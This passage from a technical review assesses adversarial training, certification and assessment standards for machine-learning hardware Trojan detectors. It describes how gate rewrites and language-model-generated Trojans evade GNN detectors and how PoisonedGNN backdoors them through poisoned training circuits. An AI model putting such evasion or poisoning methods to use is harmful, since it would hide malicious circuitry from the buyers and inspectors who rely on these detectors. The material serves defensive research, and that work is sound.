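2. It takes a batch of 16 nets and selects 10% of the Trojan nets in it.
3. For each selected net, it searches for gate replacements that most reduce the current network's suspicion.
4. It adds the disguised nets to the batch, still labelled "Trojan", and adjusts the network's weights.
5. It repeats this for the remaining batches, making ten passes through the data in all.

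Because the network changes during training, the search keeps targeting its latest weaknesses. The software disguises Trojan nets but makes no harmless variants of clean ones, so training pushes the network towards flagging more nets.

### Better detection and more false alarms

Gate replacements cut the ordinary detector's average true positive rate from 75.2% to 50.2% or less. On the same 14 Trust-Hub netlists, R-HTDetector caught 83.5% of the original Trojan nets and 78.3% to 85.6% of the attacked ones. Its average true negative rate was 94.6%, compared with 96.8% for the ordinary detector.

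The results behind these averages vary widely between circuits. The next table gives results for the α = 1 attack, with false alarm counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Netlists | Ordinary: caught before and after attack | Hardened: caught before and after attack | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven RS232 | 99% → 54% | 99% → 98% | 33 | 105 |
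| One s15850 | 48% → 24% | 74% → 65% | 97 | 162 |
| Six s35932 and s38417 | 52% → 32% | 67% → 58% | about 1,880 | about 2,080 |

Half of the average comes from results on RS232, a serial port circuit. The detector was tested on each RS232 netlist after training on the other six, and Xiao and colleagues found that such overlap greatly inflates scores. Only s15850 had no other version of the circuit in the training data. Hardening also helped there, raising the number of attacked Trojan nets caught from 9 to 24 out of 37, but one circuit is little evidence about unfamiliar designs.

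Most of the false alarms came from s35932-T100, which has 6,407 clean nets and 15 Trojan nets. R-HTDetector's true negative rate there was 69.3%, which means about 1,970 false alarms, and it correctly flagged 12 Trojan nets in the original circuit. The ordinary detector already raised about 1,840 false alarms on this netlist, so hardening isn't the main cause. But on the other 13 netlists, false alarms more than doubled with hardening, from about 170 to 380.

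The drawback of hardening was greater in a second experiment, in which Hasegawa and colleagues trained new detectors on 15 netlists from the TRIT-TC collection. A program had inserted tiny Trojans into these circuits. Hardening raised the average true positive rate under attack from about 33% to between 74.4% and 79.8%, but the true negative rate on the original circuits fell from 95.9% to 85.3%.

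On those original circuits, the hardened detector caught 81 of 86 Trojan nets instead of 66, but its false alarms rose from about 950 to 3,380. An engineer would have to check about 160 more false alarms for each extra Trojan net found. On one netlist, c3540-T001, false alarms rose from about 4 to 420, more than a third of the clean nets, while the hardened detector found only one more Trojan net in the unattacked circuit.

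Hasegawa and colleagues suggest adding disguised versions of clean nets to the training data or changing how heavily training penalises each kind of mistake. Either could reduce the false alarms, but they leave the balance between the two kinds of mistake for future work.

### Is the hardened detector just quicker to flag?

A detector can catch more disguised Trojans by flagging more nets of every kind. Lowering the ordinary detector's threshold of 0.5 would have a similar effect without any adversarial training. To test whether adversarial training does more than this, researchers could lower that threshold until the ordinary detector raised as many false alarms as the adversarially trained one, then compare how many attacked nets each caught.

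Hasegawa and colleagues don't compare the detectors at equal false-alarm rates, but a few of their circuits come close to that comparison. On s38417-T100, both detectors wrongly flagged about six clean nets. Under the α = 1 attack, the ordinary detector caught 1 of 22 Trojan nets and the hardened one caught 15. On s35932-T300, the hardened detector caught more attacked nets with fewer false alarms, so indiscriminate flagging can't explain the gains on either circuit.

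Other training settings could explain part of the difference between the two detectors' results. On the Trust-Hub circuits, the ordinary detector trained for 50 passes in batches of two, while R-HTDetector trained for ten passes in batches of 16. Training a third detector with R-HTDetector's settings but without the disguised Trojans would show how much those adversarial examples contribute.

### Why the theorem doesn't guarantee detection

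In Hasegawa and colleagues' own tests, R-HTDetector missed about 94 of 553 Trojan nets under the α = 1 attack, including 20 of the 22 in s35932-T200. These results contradict their theorem that the hardened detector identifies every disguise the α attacks produce.

The proof treats each net as a point whose coordinates are its structural feature values. The original net is one corner of a box, and its best possible disguise is the opposite corner. Hasegawa and colleagues argue that gate replacements move each value in only one direction, so every weaker disguise lies inside the box. They assume that if a "well-trained" detector labels both corners "Trojan" and no clean training example lies inside the box, it will label everything inside the box "Trojan" too.

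The earlier four-input AND gate illustrates the gap. Splitting it into three gates changed the number of gate inputs one level back from four to two, and the number two levels back from zero to four. The box with these two points as opposite corners also contains a net with counts of three and two. A network can fit both corners perfectly and still classify that net as clean, because ordinary training doesn't ensure that every point in the box gets the same label.

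A harmless three-input gate fed by one two-input gate would also have counts of three and two. If such a net appears in the clean training data, the proof's condition fails. If it appears only in a customer's circuit, a detector that uses only these two counts and behaves as the theorem requires will raise a false alarm. Fewer clean nets should fall inside the box if the detector uses more numbers, but the proof gives only an argument that clean nets are unlikely to fall there.

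The theorem also applies to nets in the detector's training data, whereas the experiment used netlists held out of training. On s35932-T200, R-HTDetector missed 11 of the 12 Trojan nets even before they were modified to evade detection. Even if the assumption about boxes were true, it would not protect nets that the detector misclassifies in their original form.

### Did anyone attack the hardened detector?

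The R-HTDetector paper gives two conflicting accounts of how the researchers made the attacked circuits. According to the set-up description, the attacker targets the ordinary detector in both tests, but according to the results section, the attacker targets whichever detector is being tested. If the set-up description is right, the experiment shows only that R-HTDetector resists disguises made for another model, which is an easier test than resisting disguises made for R-HTDetector itself.

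Judging by the published percentages, both detectors probably received the same circuits. Gate replacements add nets, so the size of an attacked Trojan depends on which replacements the attacker chose. For s35932-T100, the percentages fit Trojans of 26, 24 and 25 nets under the three versions of the attack, and these sizes are the same for both detectors. The sizes for s15850 and s38417-T300 also vary between attacks but match between detectors. Separate searches against two different networks could arrive at the same sizes by chance, but this is less likely.

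The hardened detector also scored higher on the α = ∞ attack (85.6%) than on the original Trojans (83.5%). An attacker who could query R-HTDetector would have little reason to use disguises that helped it find more of the Trojan. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an adaptive attacker, even one limited to the same gate replacements.

Training and attack also used the same 16 kinds of replacement, which Hasegawa and colleagues based on gates found in Trust-Hub Trojans. They left out other equivalent rewrites, such as adding inverters or applying De Morgan's laws, the rules for exchanging AND and OR logic.

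Zhao and Shamsi (2022), in *Graph Neural Network based Netlist Operator Detection under Circuit Rewriting*, tested rewrites of this kind on a different task, recognising which gates belong to operations such as addition and multiplication. The rewrites sharply reduced a graph neural network's accuracy. Training on rewritten circuits improved accuracy, as did giving the network information about what the gates compute as well as how they connect.

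These results suggest that a Trojan detector could learn to handle the omitted rewrites if trained on them, but they don't show that training on one kind of rewrite protects against another. Researchers could test that by training R-HTDetector on some of its 16 replacements and attacking it with the rest. Resynthesizing the whole circuit would be an even harder test, because synthesis can remove gates as well as add them, so a net's feature values can rise or fall.

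Zhao and Shamsi also give a theoretical reason to expect some limit on disguise. A rewrite that provably hid everything about a circuit that can be hidden would be an indistinguishability obfuscator, a cryptographic tool that nobody has made efficient enough for this use. This gives a buyer only modest reassurance, because an attacker just has to hide the features that one detector uses.

### Adding thousands of Trojans to the training data

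Sreekumar and colleagues tried a broader form of hardening with Robust-GNN4TJ, the retrained four-model version of GNN4TJ described earlier. GPT-4 wrote its 3,536 training Trojans without feedback from the detector, so they did not target the detector's current weaknesses. The method is therefore data augmentation rather than adversarial training in the strict sense.

On the 14 Trojans that the original toolkit had failed to catch, the results depended heavily on the type:

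| What the Trojan does | Tested | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alters results | 4 | 1 |
| Leaks data | 4 | 1 |
| Disables the circuit | 6 | 5 |
| Increases power consumption | 0 | – |
| Total | 14 | 7 |

Sreekumar and colleagues emphasise a detection rate of 60%, or six of ten Trojans, which excludes the Trojans that alter results. They excluded these because the model's internal representations of such designs overlap with those of clean ones. The overlap helps explain the failures, but a buyer can't rule out a type of Trojan in advance, so 50%, the rate with these Trojans included, is the fairer figure.

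Random flagging could explain this result, since there is no false alarm rate for clean designs to rule it out. If each of the four models independently flagged 16% of all designs at random, together they would flag about half of all designs and catch seven of the 14 Trojans on average.

The results give some evidence that the detector isn't purely guessing. It missed three of the Trojans in the AES core and flagged the other two, both of which disable the circuit. It also missed at least one Trojan in each of the memory and the serial port, so it doesn't flag any of these three hosts automatically. Estimating its false alarm rate fairly would still require many clean designs that it had not trained on.

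Unlike R-HTDetector, Robust-GNN4TJ was tested against attackers that could see its scores. The language models got a Trojan past it in more than half of the cases where the altered design worked, so one large addition of data was not enough to make it robust. Sreekumar and colleagues describe a defender who keeps retraining on newly generated Trojans, but they don't report retraining the detector on the ones that escaped, which leaves open whether repeated retraining would help.

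### Hardening detectors that read measurements

Researchers who fooled side-channel detectors by editing feature values in a dataset also tried retraining the detectors on the edited data. They report that resistance to the attack rose by more than 50%, while accuracy fell by less than 10%. If nearly all the chips in a batch of 10,000 were clean, a ten-percentage-point drop in accuracy could mean about 1,000 more false alarms.

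A newer method measures the frequencies of ring oscillators, small loops of logic that respond to electrical conditions on the chip. It groups chips by these frequencies and trains on the clearest members of each group, so it needs no golden chip (a reference chip known to be free of Trojans). It then adds adversarial training. *Adversarial Attack Resilient ML-Assisted Golden Free Approach for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) reports 99.05% accuracy with no infected chips missed, so all the errors must be false alarms. If a third of the tested chips were clean, the detector would have wrongly flagged nearly 3% of them.

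The assumed attacker doesn't know the parameters of the customer's detector and has to design the disguise on a substitute model. This assumption is reasonable for a foundry that must finish the chips before the customer inspects them. But if the foundry later obtained the detector, it could design the next batch against the hardened model, which would be a harder test. *Adversarially Robust Hardware Trojan Detection with Synthetic Data Augmentation* (Ghimire, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses synthetic data to harden side-channel detection.

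*EVAX* (2026), first presented in 2022, describes a way to automatically generate evasive examples for detectors that monitor running processors. One network produces artificial readings for a chosen type of attack, and a second classifies readings as real or artificial. The developers then add the artificial readings to the detector's training data. They keep the second network separate from the detector because recognising an artificial reading is a different task from recognising an attack.

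The generated readings are meant to be very hard to distinguish from those of harmless programs. This makes them useful training data, but training on them may also teach the detector to flag harmless programs, as happened when Kosasih's detector was retrained on hidden cache attacks.

### Testing a detector again after hardening

A stronger test would freeze the hardened detector and let a new attacker search for ways to evade it. Outside hardware security, *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) reports such a test on detectors of online influence campaigns. The worst miss rate was 81% after training on fixed examples and 23% after training attackers and detectors together.

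A test on circuits would have to give the attacker a fixed number of queries and allow rewrites that the developers had not included in training. The researchers would have to count the Trojans that escape detection completely and the false alarms on clean designs from unfamiliar host families. They could then add the successful disguises to the training data, retrain the detector, and repeat the attack. One round isn't enough, because the retrained neural network in the earlier malware experiments resisted the attacks at first but had failed by the seventh round.

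Such tests may not need much computing. If the attack by Wang and colleagues needs as few queries against Trojan detectors as it did against other hardware-security tools, researchers could repeat it after every retraining.

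## What can be proved about a detector's answers?

Testing shows how a detector handles the attacks that testers tried, while a mathematical proof can cover every change in a stated set, including changes nobody has thought of. Researchers can produce such proofs for decision trees, neural networks and even training procedures, but nobody appears to have published one that covers the functionally equivalent rewrites attackers use to hide Trojans.

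### What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate involves a model f, an input x and a set A(x) of all the versions of x that an attacker could produce. It proves that the attacker can't change the answer:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in A(x)

Most research defines A(x) by distance. Cullen and colleagues start from the nearest input that gets a different answer:

r* = smallest distance from x to any x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x)

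A certification method finds a number r and proves that it is smaller than r*, the size of the smallest change that alters the detector's answer, so no change of size r or less can alter the answer. The size might be the largest change to any single feature or the straight-line distance between the original and changed rows of features.

The most useful certificates for a Trojan detector would cover its "Trojan" answers on known Trojans, because they would show that no disguise in the set hides those Trojans from the detector.

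### Following every change through a model

Checking each possible change separately soon becomes impractical, because an attacker who can flip 20 yes-or-no features can produce about a million versions of every input. In *Certifying Machine Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2022) avoid these separate checks by using abstract interpretation, a software-checking technique that follows ranges of values through a program instead of single values. They write both the attacker and the model as small programs and analyse the two together.

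Their example is a decision tree with two features, x1 and x2. To connect it with Trojan detection, suppose that the features are two counts describing a net and that the tree works like this:

- If x2 is above 10, the net is clean.
- If x2 is 10 or less, the net is clean when x1 is 5 or less and a Trojan when x1 is above 5.

The attacker has a budget of 10 units. Lowering x1 by up to 1 uses 5 units and is possible only while x1 is between 0 and 10. Raising x2 by up to 1 uses 4 units and is possible only while x2 is between 5 and 10.

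For a net with x1 = 6 and x2 = 8, suppose the attacker lowers x1 *a* times and raises x2 *b* times. The budget requires 5a + 4b ≤ 10, so *b* can't be more than 2 and x2 can't rise above 10. But lowering x1 once brings it to 5, and the tree then labels the net clean. The table gives the results for this net and two others:

| Net (x1, x2) | Original answer | What the attacker can reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
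| (6, 8) | Trojan | x1 as low as 4, or x2 as high as 10 | Evasion possible |
| (8, 8) | Trojan | x1 as low as 6, or x2 as high as 10 | Certified |
| (5, 11) | Clean | x1 as low as 3, x2 stuck at 11 | Certified |

Calzavara and colleagues use the nets in the top and bottom rows. The middle row is an added example of the case a buyer cares about most, a Trojan that this attacker cannot hide.

The analysis never certifies an input on which an attack could succeed, but it can fail to certify a safe one. For instance, a simpler version of the method fails on (5, 11) because it records how far x2 might move but not that the attacker can't move it from 11. Calzavara and colleagues report that their bounds on the error rate under attack were exact in most cases on three public datasets, none of them about hardware.

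The same approach works for neural networks built from simple functions, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Cullen and colleagues warn that such methods need a lot of time and memory on large networks. That would probably not be the main obstacle for Trojan detectors. The 11-number detector, for example, has only 350 hidden units.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing treats the model as a black box. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ, Cullen and colleagues give the certified distance as

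r = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)]

Here p1 is a lower estimate of the winning answer's share of the vote, p2 is an upper estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If σ is 1, p1 is 90% and p2 is 10%, then r is about 1.28. For a detector that reads counts, this would cover changing one count by one (a distance of 1), but not changing two counts by one each (a distance of about 1.41).

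Smoothing works with almost any model, and computers can process the copies in parallel. But the guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the original model's single answer. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because the software estimates the vote shares from a sample.

Another version of smoothing, designed for graphs, classifies random pieces of the graph and takes a vote. This is meant to stop backdoors because the attacker's marker should be missing from most of the pieces. Alrahis and colleagues tried it on the models they had backdoored in *PoisonedGNN*. They took 20 pieces of each test circuit, each with ten random nodes and everything within two connections of them.

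This was the voting defence mentioned earlier, which classified every circuit as clean, with or without a marker, and cut accuracy to 20% or less. Alrahis and colleagues explain that this happened because the pieces didn't contain the Trojans. The attack's 100% success rate therefore isn't evidence of a strong backdoor, because the vote would have missed the same Trojans without a marker.

The method relies on whatever makes a graph malicious being spread widely enough to appear in most of the pieces, but a Trojan is usually a small cluster. If each of the 20 pieces independently had a 20% chance of including enough of the Trojan to reveal it, a majority would do so in only about one in 1,800 tests. The markers were at least 20% of a circuit's size, so sampling was probably more likely to lose the Trojan than the marker.

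Flagging a design if any piece looks infected would suit Trojan detection better, but it would raise more false alarms. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of clean pieces, about 64% of clean designs would have at least one flagged piece.

### Guarantees about poisoned training data

A different kind of certificate gives an upper limit on the damage that bad training examples can do. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) sorts the existing methods into four groups.

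Ensemble methods are the easiest to follow. The developer divides the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote of their outputs. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its group. If nine models all output "Trojan", four poisoned examples can change at most four votes, and "Trojan" still wins five to four. This holds however the attacker alters those four examples, including their labels.

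This would cover the smallest attack in *PoisonedGNN*, which poisoned four circuits, but it would need far more data. Those experiments had at most 24 training circuits, so each of the nine models would train on only two or three, and all nine would have to agree. If one contributor supplies many circuits, putting them all in the same group would limit that contributor to one vote.

The other groups of methods have different drawbacks:

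- Smoothing methods add noise to the training data, but their proofs usually cover only particular kinds of corruption, such as changed labels or a fixed backdoor pattern.
- Methods based on differential privacy limit the influence of each training example, often by adding enough noise to make the model less accurate.
- Some proofs apply to only one type of model. The ones for graph neural networks require the developer to know which examples might be corrupted and by how much.

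Taheri and colleagues propose a more general method that treats training as a path through the space of possible model weights. They use examples of poisoned training runs to train a second network as a barrier between weights that keep the model accurate and weights that don't. A statistical bound then limits how often a new run is likely to break the barrier's conditions. They tested the method on image datasets, where it certified robustness to useful amounts of corruption.

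The certificate covers poisoning that changes a training example's features but not its label, so it doesn't apply to the relabelled circuits in *PoisonedGNN*. It limits the drop in accuracy over a whole test set, which doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a good backdoor hardly changes accuracy on ordinary circuits. None of these certificates helps if the company that trains the model is dishonest, because the company can change the finished model directly.

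### Why equivalent rewrites escape

Distance is a poor measure of what an attacker can do to a circuit. In the earlier example, replacing a four-input AND gate with three smaller ones changed three of the output net's feature values by 2, 4 and 1. That is a straight-line distance of about 4.6, well outside the smoothing radius of 1.28, although the circuit still does the same thing.

Reaching 4.6 with the same noise would require at least 99.9998% of the noisy copies to get the same answer, and confirming that share would take more than a million copies for each net. A 90% vote would be enough if the noise had a standard deviation of about 3.6, but that much noise would obscure differences between counts of 0 and 4.

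A distance certificate also covers many changes that no attacker could make, such as adding a wire that breaks a design rule. A detector might fail certification because of an impossible circuit and still be vulnerable to an easy circuit rewrite outside the distance limit. Coverage also depends on how distance is measured. With straight-line distance, a radius of 1.28 over 51 features covers an equal change to all of them only if each moves by less than 0.18.

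Gohil and colleagues, whose *AttackGNN* rewrites fall outside existing certificates, leave a suitable one for future work.

The rule-based attacker of Calzavara and colleagues is a better starting point because it limits the attacker's actions rather than the size of the change in feature values. Developers could work out how much each type of gate replacement can change a net's features, give the attacker a budget of, say, five replacements, and certify the detector against all combinations within that budget. The same analysis could check the assumption in R-HTDetector's theorem that every point in the box it uses gets the same label.

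Two problems would remain. The ranges would have to cover every possible circuit surrounding a replacement, so they might be too wide to certify much. Replacing gates also creates new Trojan nets, which a certificate for the original nets would not cover. A proof that even one original net stays flagged would still be valuable.

### Reducing circuits to a standard form first

The detector would be immune to equivalent rewrites if software first converted every circuit to a standard form that depended only on what the circuit does. If c is the conversion and x′ is an equivalent rewrite of x, then

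c(x′) = c(x), so f(c(x′)) = f(c(x))

This would work for rewrites of any size and for any detector f. For circuits without memory, one such standard form is a truth table, which lists the circuit's output for every possible input. The table has 16 rows for a four-input circuit but about 18 billion billion for a 64-input one.

If a conversion were fast for every circuit, an engineer could check equivalence quickly by converting two circuits and comparing the results. Conversion therefore has the same worst-case limit as equivalence checking. Circuits with memory are harder still, because two of them can store the same information in different ways.

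Software could standardise small regions instead. There are only 65,536 functions of four inputs and one output, few enough to store a preferred circuit for each. Replacing each region with its preferred circuit would erase any rewrite confined to that region. But an attacker could spread a trigger over several regions, and different wiring could change where the software draws the boundaries.

Running ordinary synthesis before the detector is a weaker form of the same idea. This removed the marker in *PoisonedGNN*, but synthesis tools are designed to improve a circuit rather than convert it to a standard form, so two equivalent circuits can come out different.

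*CircuitGate* (2026) gives some idea of how much such differences affect learned models. It tested models on circuits written entirely with two-input AND gates and inverters, a format in which equivalent circuits can still differ. The test applied four standard synthesis transformations to 20 circuits and measured how similar each model's internal representations were before and after, with 1 meaning a perfect match. *CircuitGate* had the highest average, 0.83. Three general-purpose graph neural networks scored between 0.58 and 0.84 on the individual transformations.

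The scores show that even a model designed to recognise what a circuit does can rate equivalent circuits as noticeably different. These models were not Trojan detectors, though, and nobody chose the transformations to fool them. The scores also don't guarantee how a model will rate circuits that weren't tested.

Even a perfect standard form would protect only against changes that preserve the circuit's exact behaviour. An attacker who chooses different trigger signals, as in *ATTRITION*, changes the circuit's function and therefore its standard form. Converting a circuit to standard form might also remove some of the unusual wiring that detectors use to recognise triggers.

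### Promising an error rate instead

Conformal prediction guarantees how often the answers will be right across many circuits, but not that the answer for a particular circuit is right. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, describe it as a wrapper that works around any trained model and gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and a lower rate produces larger sets.

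Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2023), in *Risk-Aware and Explainable Framework for Ensuring Guaranteed Coverage in Evolving Hardware Trojan Detection*, applied this to Trojans. Their method keeps some labelled circuits out of training for calibration. It gives each one a score for how strange it looks as an example of its own class. It then tries each possible label k on a new circuit and calculates a p-value:

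p(k) = (calibration circuits of class k at least as strange as the new one) / (all calibration circuits of class k)

A low p-value means that the new circuit would be an unusual member of that class. The method drops labels whose p-value is at or below the chosen error rate ε and keeps the rest. The guarantee is

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

Comparing circuits only within their own class makes this guarantee hold for each class separately, so at most 5% of Trojan circuits and at most 5% of clean circuits should lose their correct label. Without that step, a method could meet a 5% overall error rate while getting most of the Trojans wrong, because there are so few of them. If only one circuit in 1,000 is infected, the 5% limit for clean circuits still allows about 50 false alarms for each Trojan.

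### What the Trojan experiment found

Vishwakarma and Rezaei took their features from conditional statements in Trust-Hub source code. They created what they call "evolved" Trojans with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to produce examples that another can't tell from real ones. The calibration data had 470 clean examples, 33 Trojan-infected ones from Trust-Hub and 117 evolved ones. The underlying model was logistic regression.

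| Chosen error rate | Measured error rate | Average number of labels in a set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 1.04 |
| 10% | 10.2% | 0.94 |
| 20% | 20.4% | 0.81 |

The measured error rates are very close to the chosen ones, and most sets seem to contain a single label, so the answers are specific enough to be useful. An average set size below 1 means some sets are empty. Vishwakarma and Rezaei treat an empty set as "I don't know" and pass the circuit to a person.

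The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the calibration and test examples came from the same randomly divided collection. The evolved Trojans are also rows of feature values, not circuits, and some may not correspond to any working circuit. An overall error rate of 4.9% means about 30 wrong sets in a test group of roughly 620. That is probably close to the number of Trust-Hub Trojans in the group, so the overall rate alone can't show how well the method handled them.

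Vishwakarma and Rezaei also overstate the guarantee in one of their examples. For circuit 4, the p-values were 0.114 for clean, 0.053 for infected and 0.119 for evolved. All three are above 0.05, so no label is ruled out and the set contains all three. They report the circuit as an evolved Trojan with a 95% guarantee because that label has the highest p-value, but the guarantee applies to the whole set, not to one label picked from it.

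The guarantee also weakens when a buyer checks many circuits. The paper's formula gives a chance of at least 1 − nε that all n sets are right, where ε is the error rate for each set. At a 5% error rate, this lower bound reaches zero for 20 circuits, and the buyer should expect about one wrong set among them.

In a follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Hardware Trojan Detection Using Multimodal Deep Learning*, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2024) combined the p-values of two detectors, one using a circuit's graph and the other a table of features. They scored the result by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1), so lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The combination scored 0.159, compared with 0.180 and 0.191 for the separate detectors. They acknowledge that the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated and that the combined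 detector may miss many Trojans.

### How few Trojans limit the promise

The p-value formula as printed leaves out the new circuit, which the guarantee needs when there are few examples. The corrected version adds one to both numbers:

p(k) = (calibration circuits of class k at least as strange + 1) / (all calibration circuits of class k + 1)

Suppose a company has 19 Trojan circuits for calibration and receives a new circuit that looks less like a Trojan than any of them. The p-value for "Trojan" is then (0 + 1)/(19 + 1), or 5%, which is the lowest value possible with 19 calibration circuits. At a chosen error rate of 4% or 1%, the "Trojan" label therefore stays in every set, and the method can't rule out a Trojan in any circuit.

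The limit comes from the evidence, not the formula. If a new circuit is a Trojan of the same kind as the other 19, it has a one in 20 chance of being the strangest of the 20. A company that cleared every circuit stranger than all 19 would therefore clear 5% of such Trojans. The uncorrected formula gives the strangest circuit a p-value of zero, which would seem to justify clearing it at any error rate.

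To clear circuits at a 1% error rate, a company needs at least 99 Trojan circuits for calibration, and at least 999 for a 0.1% rate. With the 33 Trust-Hub examples of Vishwakarma and Rezaei, the lowest possible p-value is 1/34, or about 2.9%, but some of their published p-values for the Trojan class are much lower, such as 0.002. A common variant that breaks ties at random can give such values and still keep the average error rate correct, but whether a circuit passes then depends partly on chance.

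### When the attacker chooses the circuit

The guarantee requires the calibration circuits and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In the example, each of the 20 Trojans must be equally likely to be the strangest. Bellotti and Zhao note that this is the only assumption about the data, and that it is weaker than the usual assumption that examples are drawn independently from one source.

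The guarantee fails against an adaptive attacker, who chooses which Trojan to deliver. Suppose the method clears 5% of Trojans, and an attacker with a copy of it tests 100 versions of a Trojan. If the results are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that the method clears at least one. The attacker delivers that one, so a Trojan passes almost every time instead of one time in 20. The calculation behind the guarantee is still correct, but only for Trojans picked at random.

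Unfamiliar designs can break the assumption even without an attacker. Bellotti and Zhao warn that any model is at risk when the population changes over time or when later cases differ from the development data. A new host family is one such change. They also recommend checking that the promised error rate holds in practice, which requires recent circuits with known answers.

Training on evolved Trojans may help the model recognise more variants, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. That would require the generated examples to resemble the Trojans attackers will deliver, and attackers can change their designs after seeing the examples.

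### Certifying a model against one attack

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes the attacker in the statistical test. It measures a model's adversarial risk, the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly until an attack changes its answer. It uses the attack settings, such as the number of steps, that make this risk highest. A model passes if the test can reject the possibility that this worst-case risk is above a chosen limit. The test also caps the chance of wrongly passing a model, at 5% in the paper's experiments.

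They tested nine image classifiers with 1,000 images and a risk limit of 10%. By their formula, a model passes only if the worst settings fool it on about 80 images or fewer. The cutoff is lower than 100, which is 10% of the images, to allow for an unusually lucky sample. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and adversarial training improved safety but lowered ordinary accuracy.

The test needs only a count of successful attacks, so it could work with circuit rewrites. The ten synthesis restrictions in *AttackGNN*, for instance, could serve as the attack's settings. If no attack succeeds on any of n infected circuits, the formula reduces to

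p = (1 − risk limit)ⁿ

To bring p below 5%, the detector would have to withstand attacks on 29 circuits without a failure for a 10% limit, and on 299 for a 1% limit. A perfect record on 14 circuits, a common number in the Trojan studies, gives p = 0.23 for the 10% limit, which is weak evidence. The circuits would also have to be a random sample of the Trojans a buyer might receive, and Trust-Hub's groups of near-copies are not.

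*PROSAC* certifies a model against one named attack with a fixed budget, so a pass does not cover other attacks. Its adversarial risk measure also counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. A detector that already missed every Trojan would have an adversarial risk of zero on infected circuits and would pass, so a buyer would also need its ordinary detection rate. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the test limits only false "safe" verdicts and may fail a safe model.

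### Does a certificate make a detector secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security, partly because a certificate can't show whether an input has already been tampered with. A well-disguised Trojan could therefore receive a certified "clean" verdict. They conclude that certification gives a reliable warning only when an input has no certificate.

Certificates can help attackers, because a published radius shows how large a change must be to have any chance of working. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A checking service that gave them to every customer would also give them to dishonest vendors.

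Cullen and colleagues also answer two objections. They agree with the first, that partial protection is better than none, but think false confidence is likely to cancel the benefit. The second is that researchers write for specialists and aren't responsible for what the public expects. Cullen and colleagues reply that managers and customers will eventually rely on the same claims without knowing their limits.

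A certificate can rule out some disguised Trojans. Suppose a detector labels a delivered circuit clean, and a certificate proves that no sequence of up to five allowed gate replacements would change that label. If the vendor had disguised a detectable Trojan with five replacements, and an allowed replacement could undo each one, then undoing all five would produce a circuit that the detector flags. The certificate proves that this can't happen, so it rules out that disguise. It can't rule out a disguise that needed six replacements or a Trojan that the detector would have missed without any disguise.

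## What would an outside assessor have to test?

An outside assessor would have to test a detector on unfamiliar circuits, let skilled attackers try to get Trojans past it, and check where its training data came from. No published scheme seems to require all of this for a learned hardware detector, but existing standards cover parts of it, and researchers have tried certifying malware detectors, a related kind of tool.

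### What existing schemes cover

Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating the security of computer products. A vendor lists security claims about a product, and an independent laboratory checks them and looks for weaknesses. A vendor could claim that its detector resists disguised Trojans, but the framework is general, so somebody would still have to work out how to test that claim on circuits. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning would help describe the threat, because it sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, but it does not set a pass mark.

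The international hardware standard ISO/IEC 17825 (2024) treats side channels as a threat. It describes how laboratories test cryptographic modules for secrets that leak through power use, emissions or timing. The test doesn't involve a detector, and a module that passes could still contain a Trojan. Even so, the standard is a good model because it states its limits clearly. According to the standard, the test can give only low to medium assurance because the laboratory treats the module as a closed box, and attackers with more resources may break a module that passed.

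The aerospace standard AS6171, which covers suspect and counterfeit electronic parts, matches the amount of testing to the risk and requires accredited laboratories (Azarian, 2022, *SAE AS6171*). It lists 69 signs of counterfeiting, such as damaged terminals or the wrong materials, and rates a test plan by its average confidence of finding them. The default plan, for moderate risk, has a target of 65%.

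However, SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) excludes tampered devices, the category that includes hardware Trojans, from this rating. In 2022 Azarian's committee was developing a method for such devices called netlist assurance, which analyses a netlist recovered from a finished chip. No published version seems to exist yet.

An average would also be a poor way to rate Trojan detection. A plan that always finds nine kinds of Trojan and never finds a tenth averages 90%, but an attacker who knows this will use the tenth. AS6171 does at least require the laboratory to list the defects a plan can't find.

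The standard that comes closest to covering learned detectors is ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks. In part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) explain how to use formal methods, which can produce a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated part 3, on statistical tests, as a draft for comment, so the final text may differ. The draft requires developers to describe the conditions a network should withstand and to set pass marks before testing.

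The draft covers adversarial robustness in a few lines. One measure is how often a network makes mistakes when an attacker can change each input by no more than a fixed amount, a measure that suits images better than circuits. An assessor can also judge robustness by how far performance drops under difficult conditions, but a detector that flags every circuit would show no drop.

A more useful idea in the draft is to test on pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. For a Trojan detector, each pair could be an infected circuit before and after a rewrite that preserves its function. Similar pairs of clean circuits would expose a detector that flags any rewritten circuit.

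### Certifying the data, the training and the model

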